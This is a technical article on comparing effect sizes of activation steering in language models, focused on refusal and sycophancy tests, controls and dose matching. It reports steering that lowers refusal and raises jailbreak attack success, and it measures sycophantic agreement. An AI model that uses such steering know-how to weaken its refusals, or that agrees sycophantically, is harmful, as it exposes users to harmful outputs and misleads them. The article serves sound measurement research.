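| Glass's delta | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Probability of superiority | 55% | 81% |
| Cliff's delta | 0.10 | 0.63 |

On the left, one reply in ten changes from complete refusal to complete compliance, while on the right, the model becomes slightly less reluctant in every reply and may still refuse every request.

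The last two rows are rank-based measures, which use only the order of the scores. The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen unsteered reply scores higher than a randomly chosen steered one, counting ties as half. Cliff's delta is the chance that the unsteered reply scores higher minus the chance that it scores lower. With only two possible scores, as on the left, Cliff's delta equals the difference in rates.

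Rank-based measures use only the order of the scores, so they don't assume that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 8 to 9. But they still depend on the prompt mix, because mixed prompts spread the scores more widely and make the two sets overlap more. If the scores were normally distributed, the probability of superiority would be 61% for sycophancy, 76% for refusal on uniform prompts and 59% for refusal on mixed prompts, so the ranking of the two behaviors would reverse, as it did for d.

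An ordinal model keeps the order of the scores and also estimates a size. The most common kind assumes that each score covers a stretch of a hidden continuous scale, and that steering moves replies along that scale. For every level k of the rubric, it sets

log-odds of scoring above k = cₖ + b × z

where z is 0 without steering and 1 with it. The constants cₖ place the boundaries between scores wherever the data put them, so the gaps between levels can be unequal. The shift b is the same at every boundary.

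Suppose a judge sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal and full compliance, and steering changes their shares from 60%, 20% and 20% to 36%, 24% and 40%. The odds of a full refusal fall from 1.5 to 0.56, and the odds of at least a partial refusal fall from 4 to 1.5. Both odds ratios are 0.375, so a single log-odds shift of ln(0.375), or about −0.98, describes the whole change.

The odds ratio can differ between boundaries. If steering turned full refusals into partial ones but produced no more full compliance, the odds would change at one boundary and not at the other, and the average shift would not match the change at either. Checking each boundary is easy and shows the team what kind of change the steering caused. If the same prompts are sampled repeatedly, the ordinal model needs a term for each prompt, as the multilevel model for rates does.

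### The case for raw units

Baguley argues that researchers should usually report effects in their original units, with confidence intervals. A raw difference doesn't depend on the variance, so it avoids the problems that come from standardizing. He objects to standardizing even when the SD is chosen carefully, because it replaces a known unit with one that changes with the sample, the instrument and the design of the study. This works against the purpose of standardizing, which is to make different scales comparable.

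An article in The Psychologist, a magazine for British psychologists, argues instead that standardized effects help readers compare results when a measure is specific to one study's materials, as many psychological measures are. It says raw units are sufficient for outcomes such as weight gain or IQ, and cites Grissom and Kim's recommendation to report both kinds of effect when the raw units are meaningful.

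A ten-point change in judge score on a newly written sycophancy rubric means little to someone who hasn't read the rubric, and dividing it by an SD of 25 doesn't explain what changed in the replies. It would help more to show example replies that scored 40 and 50, or to report how many replies passed a level that the rubric describes in words.

The two sides disagree more about what to emphasize than about what to publish. If a team reports the raw averages, the unsteered and steered SDs, the correlation between paired scores and the number of prompts, readers can calculate any version of d. They can't recover the raw change of 10 points from a published d of 0.40 alone. The raw change should come first, and a standardized effect is worth adding when two behaviors have no common unit but their prompts were chosen in similar ways.

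### Logit margins

Logit margins seem to avoid the problem because they are all in log-odds, so comparing them across behaviors was a natural choice for early work on steering.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues defined "steerability" as the slope of a straight line fitted to a vector's average logit margins at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 2 means that raising the multiplier by 1 raises the average margin by about 2. Because the slope uses all seven measurements, it is less sensitive to an odd result at any one multiplier. A negative slope shows that the vector moves the margin opposite to the intended direction.

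A single slope can't distinguish a weak response from one that levels off. Suppose the margins for two behaviors both rise by 0.8 at a multiplier of 0.5. One keeps rising at the same rate, for a total increase of 2.4 at a multiplier of 1.5, while the other levels off at a total increase of 1. Negative multipliers lower each margin by the same amounts. The fitted slopes are 1.6 and 0.83, although the vectors work equally well at low multipliers.

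Averages also hide differences between prompts. In several of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts. In some datasets, including one on preferring immediate rewards, the responses formed two clusters, so the average described few of the prompts.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed this up on 36 of these kinds of datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. They reported the average per-prompt change in margin at a multiplier of 1 as the effect size, and the share of prompts with a negative change as a measure of unreliability. About a third of all prompts moved the wrong way, with shares in individual datasets ranging from 3% to 50%. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses both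 measures and keeps the slope to rank the datasets. (Its "steerability" covers both effect size and reliability, so the word doesn't mean the same as in the 2024 paper.)

If the changes follow a normal curve, a wrong-way share of 3% corresponds to a paired d of 1.9, a third to 0.43, and 50% to zero. When the changes form two clusters, this correspondence no longer holds, and the direct count of wrong-way changes is more trustworthy.

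The count also has the advantage of using only the direction of each change, so stretching the scale can't alter it, even if each behavior's scale is stretched by a different amount. That makes it easier to defend across behaviors than an average change in logits. But it ignores the size of the changes, so a vector that raised every margin by 0.01 would get a perfect count despite having no practical effect.

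#### Why one logit can mean different things

A margin compares the scores of two particular answers, so it depends on which answers a dataset uses. Some datasets ask for "Yes" or "No" and others for "A" or "B". Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector often worked better when a particular one of the two answers matched the behavior, even though they had balanced the answers in the training data. "Yes" tended to be easier to steer toward than "No". The preference between "A" and "B" varied by dataset, with the corrigibility questions favoring "B" and a set about self-awareness favoring "A". If two behaviors use different answer formats, part of the difference in their slopes may come from the format. Averaging over both answer positions balances this bias within a dataset but doesn't make an A/B dataset equivalent to a Yes/No one.

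How much a given change in margin alters the rate also depends on the spread of the margins. Suppose steering lowers every margin by 1 in two tests that both start at 50%, and the margins are normally distributed. If their SD is 2, the rate falls to 31%. If it is 5, the rate falls only to 42%. Dividing the change by the SD gives 0.5 and 0.2, which are the probit shifts of the two rates. The standardized change is therefore a better guide to how many answers flip, while the raw change better measures how far the vector moves the margin on a typical prompt. Researchers comparing tendencies should keep the raw logits, because standardizing would make the result depend on the prompt mix again.

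The vectors' lengths can also distort the comparison. Braun and colleagues found larger effects in datasets where the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. They take this as a sign that the model represents those behaviors by a single consistent direction. Averaging similar differences also produces a longer vector, however. If the differences all have the same length, an average cosine similarity of 0.6 between them gives a vector about two and a half times as long as a similarity of 0.1, so a multiplier of 1 changes the activations much more. Length can't fully explain the larger effects, because datasets with greater agreement also had fewer prompts on which steering moved the behavior the wrong way, and a larger change in the same direction wouldn't by itself reduce their number.

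### Does a hallucination vector move refusal more than hallucination?

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of preventative steering on two behaviors measured in different ways. Preventative steering adds a vector for an unwanted trait while a model is fine-tuned on data that shows the trait. This is meant to reduce the training pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. The experimenter removes the vector before testing.

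One study fine-tuned three models on data containing hallucinations, with a vector applied at coefficients from 0 to 3. At each coefficient, it measured how strongly the replies showed hallucination and how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. It concluded that the vector acts on refusal "more strongly than on hallucination itself".

The refusal measure is the percentage of attacks that succeed. The hallucination measure is the average score from a judge that rates each reply from 0 to 100, which the audit also reports as a percentage. A value of 77% therefore means that 77 in 100 attacks succeeded for refusal, but that the average rating was 77 for hallucination.

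Hallucination started above 96% in all three models. The table assumes a start of 98% and converts the change in attack success to d. The last column gives the SD of the unsteered hallucination scores at which the two standardized effects would be equal:

| Model | Attack success | Converted d | Hallucination score | SD for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% to 22.0% | 0.94 | 98 to 94.6 | 3.6 |
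| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% to 4.4% | 2.2 | 98 to 77.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% to 6.3% | 2.8 | 98 to 70.0 | 10.1 |

The claim holds easily in points, since attack success fell by 39 to 85 points and hallucination fell by at most 30, even if it started at 100%. The claim also holds in log-odds if we treat the hallucination score as a rate, unless that score started within about a point of 100%.

The audit reports no standard deviations, so we can't tell whether the ranking of the two behaviors survives standardizing. If the baseline SD was below the value in the last column, hallucination moved further by Glass's delta. This is quite possible, because scores averaging 98 out of 100 have little room to vary. With a baseline SD of 5, the hallucination effect on Qwen 2.5 7B would be 4.1, well above refusal's 2.2. But if the SD rose to 30 after steering, the pooled SD would be 21.5 and the effect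 would be only about 1. Which behavior moved more would then depend on whether we divide by the baseline SD or the pooled SD.

Tang and colleagues also point out that most of the change in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, near the top of the scale, a judge may give the same rating to a reply full of invented facts and to one with somewhat fewer. The tendency to hallucinate could therefore fall a good deal before the score does. The averages also don't show whether a fall from 98 to 77 means that a fifth of the replies no longer contained hallucinations or that all of them contained less hallucination.

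The starting point for refusal also depended on the fine-tuning data. On Llama, attacks succeeded 61% of the time after fine-tuning on hallucination data but 8% after fine-tuning on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data eroded refusal, and that the vector mainly counteracted this. It might therefore be fairer to compare the share of the fine-tuning's effect that the vector prevented for each behavior. For hallucination, the original models' trait scores were between 4% and 34%, so on Qwen 2.5 7B the vector prevented roughly a quarter to a third of the increase. The same calculation for refusal needs the original models' attack success rates, which the audit didn't measure.

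None of this undermines the practical warning that a vector for one trait can greatly change how a model handles harmful requests while barely changing its general knowledge scores. A 39-point change in attack success matters regardless of what happened to hallucination. But to support the comparison, the experiment would need the individual judge scores and a milder round of fine-tuning that left hallucination nearer the middle of its scale.

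## Checking that both tests can register the effect

An effect measure can only use changes that the test recorded. Suppose a model refuses each of 200 harmful requests with a probability of 99.99%, and steering lowers that probability to 99%. The log-odds fall by 4.6, more than five times the drop for sycophancy in the invented case. But the team should expect to count 200 refusals without steering and 198 with it, a change of one percentage point. No formula can recover the 4.6 from those counts, because 200 refusals out of 200 are nearly as likely at a probability of 99.9% as at 99.99%, even though those probabilities differ by 2.3 in log-odds.

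Before comparing two behaviors, a team should check that each test could have shown a change. The team can look at the unsteered scores, steer in both directions, and try both an intervention that should work and random vectors that should not.

### The unsteered scores

Refusal tests are prone to floor and ceiling effects. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that chat models refuse about 90% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones, so a test that uses only one kind of prompt starts near the top or bottom of the scale.

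An unusually small spread in scores may mean that a test isn't registering the full effect. *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait* (2026) compares two groups of trainees on a four-question test. Everyone in the better group scored 30 or 40, and the variance of their scores was 25, compared with 105 in the other group. The test couldn't separate people who had learned a little from people who had learned a lot, so it probably understated the better group's lead. The paper recommends a harder test. For steering, scores that cluster at one end of the scale also distort standardized effects, because their standard deviation is small.

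The average alone can hide the problem, because a refusal rate of 50% may come from prompts that the model either always or never refuses. A histogram of scores by prompt shows this split.

This check can also expose faulty grading. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked small models trivia questions and then disputed the answers. In a pilot, the judge's verdicts were counted as 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, an implausibly high score for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The program counting the verdicts had searched for the word "correct" and found it inside "incorrect". Grading by searching the model's reply for the right answer missed 18 to 24 percentage points of capitulation, because a model that gives in often mentions the answer it is abandoning.

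### Steering in both directions

A positive and a negative coefficient together show whether a test has room on both sides. Panickssery and colleagues published the necessary scores for Llama 2 7B Chat, along with scores after fine-tuning the model for or against each behavior. The multiple-choice figures are average probabilities, and the free-text figures are GPT-4's ratings. (The judge's instructions set a scale from 0 to 10, although the paper's main text gives it as 1 to 10.)

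| Test | Coefficient −1 | Unsteered | Coefficient +1 | Fine-tuned against | Fine-tuned for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple-choice | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sycophancy, multiple-choice | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, free text | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.34 | 5.34 |
| Sycophancy, free text | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Multiple-choice refusal moves in both directions, as it should. Free-text sycophancy does too, rising by 0.68 and falling by 0.32, but it starts so close to the bottom of its scale that it could not have fallen by more than 0.58. The difference between the rise and the fall is therefore mostly due to the scale, and doesn't show that this vector is better at adding sycophancy than at removing it.

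Multiple-choice sycophancy fell toward 0.5 with both the positive and the negative coefficient. A vector that merely disturbs the model can produce that pattern, so the fall with the negative coefficient is weak evidence that the vector controls sycophancy. Free-text refusal hardly changed. Either the vector doesn't affect free text or the test can't detect its effect, and steering alone can't show which is true.

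### An intervention that ought to work

A positive control is an intervention strong enough that a working test should respond to it. Fine-tuning, shown in the last two columns of the table, serves this purpose. It moved multiple-choice refusal to 0.00 and 1.00, but free-text refusal only to 4.34 and 5.34. This makes the free-text refusal test suspect. The training used multiple-choice questions, so it might have failed to carry over to free text, but it did carry over for other behaviors. On the survival-instinct questions, where a high score means accepting shutdown, fine-tuning moved the free-text score from 4.75 to 8.86 in one direction and to 0.00 in the other.

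The multiple-choice sycophancy test has a different fault, which is that neither steering nor fine-tuning raised the score on this model. Fine-tuning the model to choose sycophantic answers lowered their probability from 0.69 to 0.48. Panickssery and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so a better training run might have raised it. Until some intervention raises the score, a vector's failure to do so is only weak evidence that the vector doesn't work.

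A system prompt is a quicker positive control. Telling the 13B model to refuse every request raised its multiple-choice refusal score from 0.78 to 0.95. Running the free-text questions with the same instruction would take minutes and would show whether the judge's score can rise.

The control has to show that the test itself can register a change. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried 29 steering configurations to correct a model's reasoning errors on medical questions, and accuracy barely changed. To check the code, Liu also used it to steer refusal, and the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.008, one-sided). That validates the code but doesn't show how hard the medical errors are to correct. Two other results from the study are more useful here. Taking a majority vote over ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage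 points on held-out questions, and steering along a more general "incorrect versus correct" direction lowered it by 12.1 points. Since the test registered both gains and losses in accuracy, the null result can be attributed to the vectors rather than to an insensitive test.

A positive control can also be too easy to pass. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in the activations that predicts whether a model is about to give in. Their best results were 0.58 and 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same method scored 1.00 at detecting whether the user had pushed back. That score rules out a broken method, but the method could still miss faint signals. To check this, they shuffled the labels and repeated the analysis, which showed that a true score of about 0.62 would have been clearly distinguishable from chance.

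### Random vectors of equal length

Any large enough disturbance changes some answers, and more on some tests than on others. A negative control measures this by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer. In the invented case, suppose random vectors lower sycophancy by 2 percentage points and refusal by 5. Most of the 20-point fall in sycophancy would then be specific to the sycophancy vector, but most of the 6-point fall in refusal would also occur with random vectors.

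*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares each vector with eight random directions at the same dose. An effect counts only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions, on the intended side. The threshold is that high because eight directions give only a rough estimate of the spread. Testing whether an effect differs from zero is not a substitute for this comparison, because with enough prompts even a random vector's small effect passes that test.

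Some studies compare a vector's effect with the largest effect among a handful of random vectors. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses five random directions to decide whether an effect is distinguishable, but warns that the maximum overstates the typical random effect. If random effects follow a bell curve, the largest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The maximum is acceptable as a threshold, but subtracting it from the measured effect would subtract too much. Using five random vectors for one behavior and twenty for the other would also set different thresholds for the two behaviors.

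The random vectors are better used to decide whether there is an effect to compare than to provide a common unit for comparing effects. Measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects, refusal moved by six units and sycophancy by four. But on a test where random vectors happen to do almost nothing, every effect would look enormous in these units.

### Recording a result when nothing moves

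A behavior that didn't respond shouldn't enter a ranking as a zero until the checks have shown that its test can register an effect. Even then, a dose larger than those tested might change the behavior. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures how large a coefficient each of many internal features needs to raise refusal by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. If a feature doesn't produce that increase by the largest coefficient tested, 20, the study records its threshold as "above 20". This keeps the feature in the analysis without assuming that it has no effect.

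Ratios need a similar rule. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) divides the side effects of steering by the change in the target trait, and computes no ratio if that trait moved by 0.05 standard deviations or less. One attempt to make a Llama model more conscientious changed the trait by 0.008, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.29, so dividing by that change would have multiplied every side effect by 125.

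The number of prompts also limits what a null result can exclude. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tests whether steering toward one behavior brings out another, and finds the second behavior in 0% of replies at every layer and coefficient in a model without special fine-tuning. As a positive control, steering with the second behavior's own vector can produce it. But each condition has only ten questions, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies how AI agents recover from tool failures, reports alongside its null results the smallest change that each comparison could reliably detect. With 114 pairs of runs, that was 17 to 19 percentage points, and the paper states that its nulls don't show equivalence.

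### Two tests that rank refusal and sycophancy in opposite orders

Gao and colleagues ran the published vectors from Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models. For the multiple-choice test they used a coefficient of 1 and measured the change in the log-likelihood margin between the two answers, which works like a logit margin. For free text they used coefficients of −2, 0 and 2 and a judge score from 0 to 10. The table gives their results with 95% intervals:

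| Model and behavior | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in free-text score |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, refusal | 3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| 7B, refusal | 2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| 13B, sycophancy | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| 7B, sycophancy | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

Steering works on refusal but not on sycophancy when the effect is measured with multiple-choice questions. The free-text tests show the reverse. Averaged over the two models, the effect is 1.11 for sycophancy (interval 0.57 to 1.75), while steering doesn't work on refusal (−0.13, interval −0.54 to 0.18). The reversal is clearer on the 7B model. On the 13B model, the interval for free-text sycophancy includes zero.

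Careless judging is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each scored all 918 replies, and the analysis used the median of the three scores. Each judge's scores alone gave estimates between 1.01 and 1.08 for sycophancy and between −0.18 and 0.00 for refusal. Two volunteers who didn't know the model or the coefficient also scored 180 of the replies. A researcher who didn't know them either settled the 17 cases where the volunteers' scores differed by three points or more. The AI judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the final human scores.

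#### Whether refusal had room to move

Gao and colleagues report changes in free-text refusal but not the unsteered scores. The best evidence for those scores is the 4.62 that Panickssery and colleagues measured on the 7B model, which is close to the middle of the scale. On average, then, refusal had room to move in both directions, and more room to fall than sycophancy had.

Even with an average of 4.62, some prompts may be stuck at the top of the scale and others at the bottom. Panickssery and colleagues' printed examples include a request to hack a friend's Instagram account, which a chat model refuses almost regardless of steering, and a question about its favorite planet, which it has little reason to refuse. GPT-5.1's scores also suggest this, since its average change for refusal was 0.00 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. That can hardly happen unless it gave nearly every reply the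 same score with and without steering. For refusal, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores but a rank correlation of only 0.65, as one would expect if most replies fell into a few clusters.

Steering did change the wording of some replies. With the refusal vector added at a coefficient of 2, the 7B model said it had no personal preferences about planets, then talked about Earth anyway. A rubric that gives high scores only to replies that withhold help may give this one a low score.

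Neither ranking is good evidence that one behavior is more steerable than the other. In the multiple-choice ranking, the refusal test responds to every intervention, but neither steering nor fine-tuning has raised the sycophancy score on the 7B model. In the free-text ranking, the sycophancy score has plenty of room to rise, but the refusal test barely responded even to fine-tuning. The free-text result still matters to someone who wants to use these particular vectors in a chatbot, because free-text replies are what users see.

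#### Relabeling the answers

An intervention can also raise a multiple-choice score by favoring an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then gave the letters new meanings without changing the vectors. A vector that had captured the idea of "expected" should have pushed toward whichever letter now had that meaning. Instead, the vectors mostly kept pushing toward the original letters. Across five reassignments, the push toward the original letters was 3.00 to 4.13, while the push toward the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

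The published refusal vector passed a simpler version of this audit, in which Gao and colleagues swapped A and B. The refusal and hallucination vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their effect after the swap. Refusal's multiple-choice gain therefore doesn't come from a preference for one letter, though the gain still didn't appear in free text. The audit takes one more run of the test and is worth doing for both behaviors, because a vector that only makes the model favor a letter can rank first without affecting the behavior.

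### A comparison from matched baselines

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, avoided much of this trouble by comparing two kinds of agreement that start at almost the same rate. In one conversation, a user makes a claim to Llama 3 8B, such as "cats are better pets than dogs", and asks whether it agrees. In another, the user claims the opposite. On seven of 25 topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, which Buchan counts as sycophantic. On six factual topics, such as whether the Earth is round, it usually agreed with the true statement and almost never with the false one.

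Buchan then added one vector, the average difference between the activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. The tests of both kinds of agreement used this vector at a coefficient of 2.0, with the same question wording and the same method of reading a yes or no from the reply. The dose therefore needs no adjustment, and the objection that each behavior may have its own dose-response curve is weaker here than for two unrelated tests.

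| | Agreement | Points | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic topics | 93.2% to 9% | −84 | −4.9 |
| True statements, as reported | 95.7% to 72% | −24 | −2.2 |
| True statements, five throughout | 95.7% to 82% | −14 | −1.6 |
| True statements, all six | 89% to 72% | −17 | −1.1 |

In the reported figures, sycophantic agreement fell 3.6 times as far as the other kind of agreement in percentage points, and 2.3 times as far in log-odds. Matching the baselines shows which kind changed more, but the ratio between the two changes still depends on the scale.

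The last two rows are included because the reported figures seem to mix two sets of statements. The baseline of 95.7% averages five of the six true statements and omits one about dinosaurs, which the model agreed with only 55% of the time. The 72% appears to cover all six. Buchan also gives relative falls of 14% in one place and 20% in another, which fit the five and the six respectively. Using the same set throughout raises the ratio of the fall in sycophantic agreement to the fall in agreement with true statements, to between 5 and 6 to 1 in percentage points and between 3 and 4 to 1 in log-odds. With all six statements, the fall from 89% to 72% also lies entirely within the fall from 93% to 9%, so sycophantic agreement moved further on any scale applied equally to both.

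A random vector, tried on some of the items, produced a gap of 7.3 points between the relative falls in the two kinds of agreement, compared with 74.6 points for the real vector. The real vector's gap is therefore not just a result of disturbing the model.

#### Floors made by the choice of statement or prompt

Sycophancy tests commonly present only the user's mistaken or debatable claim. If Buchan had done the same with the factual topics, the vector would have appeared not to harm the model's grasp of facts, because agreement with false statements started below 6% on every topic and could barely fall. Buchan could see that the vector suppresses agreement in general only because the test also included true statements.

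Changing the prompt can create a floor as well. The main test asked the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. Buchan repeated part of it with a neutral prompt and with one that cast the model as an expert, using the same vector at a coefficient of 1.0:

| Prompt | Sycophantic topics | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% to 41.1% | 100% to 96.6% |
| Neutral | 5.0% to 0.0% | 100% to 70.0% |
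| Expert | 1.7% to 1.7% | 100% to 93.3% |

Under the casual prompt, sycophantic agreement fell by 45 points and agreement with true statements fell by 3. Under the neutral prompt, the drops were 5 and 30 points. A team that had tested only the neutral prompt would have ranked the two effects the other way round, even though sycophantic agreement could not have fallen by more than 5 points. This floor explains only part of the reversal, since the effect on true statements also grew from 3 points to 30. But the neutral prompt can't show how the vector's effect on sycophancy compares with its effect on true statements, because it leaves hardly any sycophancy to remove.

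All these results come from one model. On another model, Mistral 7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which was too small a drop for Buchan to compare sycophantic agreement with factual agreement.

### Repairing a test that can't move

#### Prompts of graded difficulty

The most direct remedy is to use better prompts. To test for needless refusal, a team can use harmless requests that sound alarming. aiXamine, a service for testing language models, includes *XS Test*, which contains safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones and unsafe prompts that contrast with them. Mixing harmless but alarming requests with milder and more extreme ones produces a range of refusal probabilities, so that a weak intervention can change the model's responses to some prompts and only a strong one can change its responses to others.

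The team can then sample ten unsteered replies to each candidate prompt and keep the prompts where two to eight replies show the behavior. Doing this for both behaviors also matches their baselines. The team has to measure those baselines on fresh samples, because a prompt with a true rate of 5% will pass this filter by luck about 9% of the time and then show the behavior less often when resampled. The selected prompts also don't represent what users ask. They work for studying the model's tendencies, but a company that wants to know how many complaints steering will prevent still needs ordinary prompts.

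*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) balances its test set so that refusal of harmful prompts and of harmless ones both start at 50%. This leaves equal room for each rate to rise or fall, but the test will be insensitive to small doses if the 50% comes from combining prompts the model always refuses with prompts it never refuses. Even with a 50% baseline, a strong intervention can hide differences by pushing refusal close to its maximum. This happened at the strength used for the paper's main results, where vectors for different kinds of refusal looked almost identical. At moderate strengths, some raised refusal much more steeply than others.

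#### Probabilities in place of counts

When a team can't change the prompts, it can record the probability of an answer instead of whether the answer appeared. In the example of 200 harmful requests, the number of refusals fell only from 200 to 198, but the log-odds of refusing fell from 9.2 to 4.6. In Buchan's experiment, two thirds of the replies began with an explicit yes or no. Measuring the probability of "yes" at the start of the reply would show whether agreement with "the Earth is flat" fell from 1% to 0.1%, a change too small to detect by counting 20 replies.

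The team should convert each probability to log-odds before averaging, because raw probabilities change little near 0 and 1 even when the effect is large. The reversal for refusal and sycophancy shows that a sensitive readout may respond to something that doesn't affect the reply, so it is sensible to check that the probability and the count rise and fall together on prompts in the middle of the range.

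#### Measured floors and ceilings

Scores on a test often can't reach the ends of its printed scale. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) makes this argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a larger model's activations. He proposes judging each probe's score against a floor, the score possible from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the score possible from the full input. In one biological dataset, a probe scored 0.81 against a floor of 0.60, and in another it scored 0.57 against a floor of 0.13. Although the raw scores look very different, the probes covered 57% and 52% of the distance from floor to ceiling.

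For steering, the positive controls can supply the two reference points, so the headroom-normalized change uses a measured limit instead of an assumed one. On the 7B model, fine-tuning moved multiple-choice refusal between 0.00 and 1.00, so steering, which raised it from 0.74 to 0.89, covered 58% of the demonstrated room above the baseline. Free-text refusal moved only between 4.34 and 5.34 on a ten-point scale. For multiple-choice sycophancy, no reference intervention raised the score above the unsteered 0.69, so there is no demonstrated room from which to calculate a share.

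The measured limit depends on the intervention used to find it. Garg notes that an underestimated ceiling inflates the share recovered, and a weak system prompt would likewise inflate the share for steering. If a better prompt could raise free-text refusal to 9, a rise from 4.62 to 5.00 would cover 9% of the possible increase, rather than the 53% calculated from fine-tuning. Garg recommends choosing the comparison before looking at the scores and publishing the floor, ceiling and raw score alongside the share. A team comparing two behaviors should also use the same kind of reference intervention for both, because a weaker reference makes a behavior look easier to steer.

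## Making the dose and its cost comparable

Even when both tests can register an effect, a comparison means little if the experimenter steered one behavior harder than the other. Using the same coefficient doesn't prevent this, because the vectors it multiplies can differ in length. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used a vector of length 10.58 for autonomy and one of length 28.54 for deference. A coefficient of 3 raised those lengths to about 32 and 86. The model stayed coherent under the autonomy vector but collapsed under the deference vector. The paper concludes that coherence depends on a vector's direction as well as its size. That may be true, but this comparison can't show it, because the vector that broke the model was also much larger.

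The activations that the vector is added to also vary in size. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation length grew exponentially with depth in every model tested. The same vector may therefore overwhelm the activations at an early layer but barely change them at a late one.

The strength of steering also depends on how many token positions receive the vector. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, got the strongest steering by adding the vector at every token of the reply, and the next strongest by adding it at every second token.

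### Ways to equalize the push

In the table, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v.

| Rule | Amount added | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Common length | α × v/‖v‖ | Distance moved among the activations |
| Relative dose | c × r × v/‖v‖, where r is the activations' usual length | Push as a share of the activations |
| Data units | α × half the gap between the two sets of examples | Push as a share of that gap |
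| Divergence budget | c × v, with c set to reach a chosen divergence | Change in unrelated output |
| Quality budget | c × v, with the most effective c whose quality loss is acceptable | Permitted damage |

When behaviors are steered in the same layer of the same model, using the same push length for each is enough to move the activations equally far. For other comparisons, Raj reports the relative dose, which is the length of the push divided by the average length of the unsteered activations in that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescales the push at every token, testing doses from 0 to 1 times the length of that token's activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a relative dose to compare models of different sizes.

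The same relative dose can damage a model's output more at one layer than at another. In *Look Before You Steer*, the push from a given coefficient grows with the activation length, which in the smaller model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed 2.5 times harder at layer 24. The output lost coherence there, although each push was the same share of the activations as at layer 22.

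Data units are based on the examples used to build the vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses this kind of scale because its activations had lengths of 244 to 391 and its vectors only 33 to 59. A push as long as the activations would have been about seven times the size of any contrast in the data. Blas and colleagues define a "centroid unit" as half the distance between the average activations for statements expressing a trait and those expressing its opposite, so one unit moves from the midpoint to the trait average. Behaviors with more extreme examples get a larger push per unit, so a ranking in these units partly reflects how the experimenter wrote the examples.

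#### Matching the change in output

None of these rules accounts for how sensitive the model's output is to a push in a particular direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure this by running the steered and unsteered models on neutral prompts unrelated to the behavior and computing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the steered model gives less probability to tokens the unsteered model favored. They then adjust each vector's coefficient, without using results on the behavior itself, until the average divergence over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11.

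For small doses, the divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½ × c² × S

where S is the output's sensitivity to the vector's direction (vᵀFv, with F the Fisher information matrix). Suppose S is 0.8 for a refusal vector and 0.2 for a sycophancy vector of the same length. At a coefficient of 1, the refusal vector causes a divergence of 0.4 and the sycophancy vector 0.1. To bring both to 0.1, the team has to halve the refusal coefficient.

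The effect on the behavior grows in proportion to c, and so to the square root of the divergence κ. Doubling an effect therefore requires four times the divergence, which makes effect divided by divergence a poor way to compare behaviors. A vector that achieves 10 points at a divergence of 0.1 would achieve about 5 points at 0.025, and its "effect per unit of divergence" would double from 100 to 200 only because the team used a smaller dose.

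Capping divergence is less strict than matching it across behaviors. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries a fixed set of coefficients and picks the largest one that keeps the divergence below a threshold. If the coefficients are widely spaced, the divergence might be 0.06 for one behavior and 0.10 for another, which alone would make the second effect about 29% larger.

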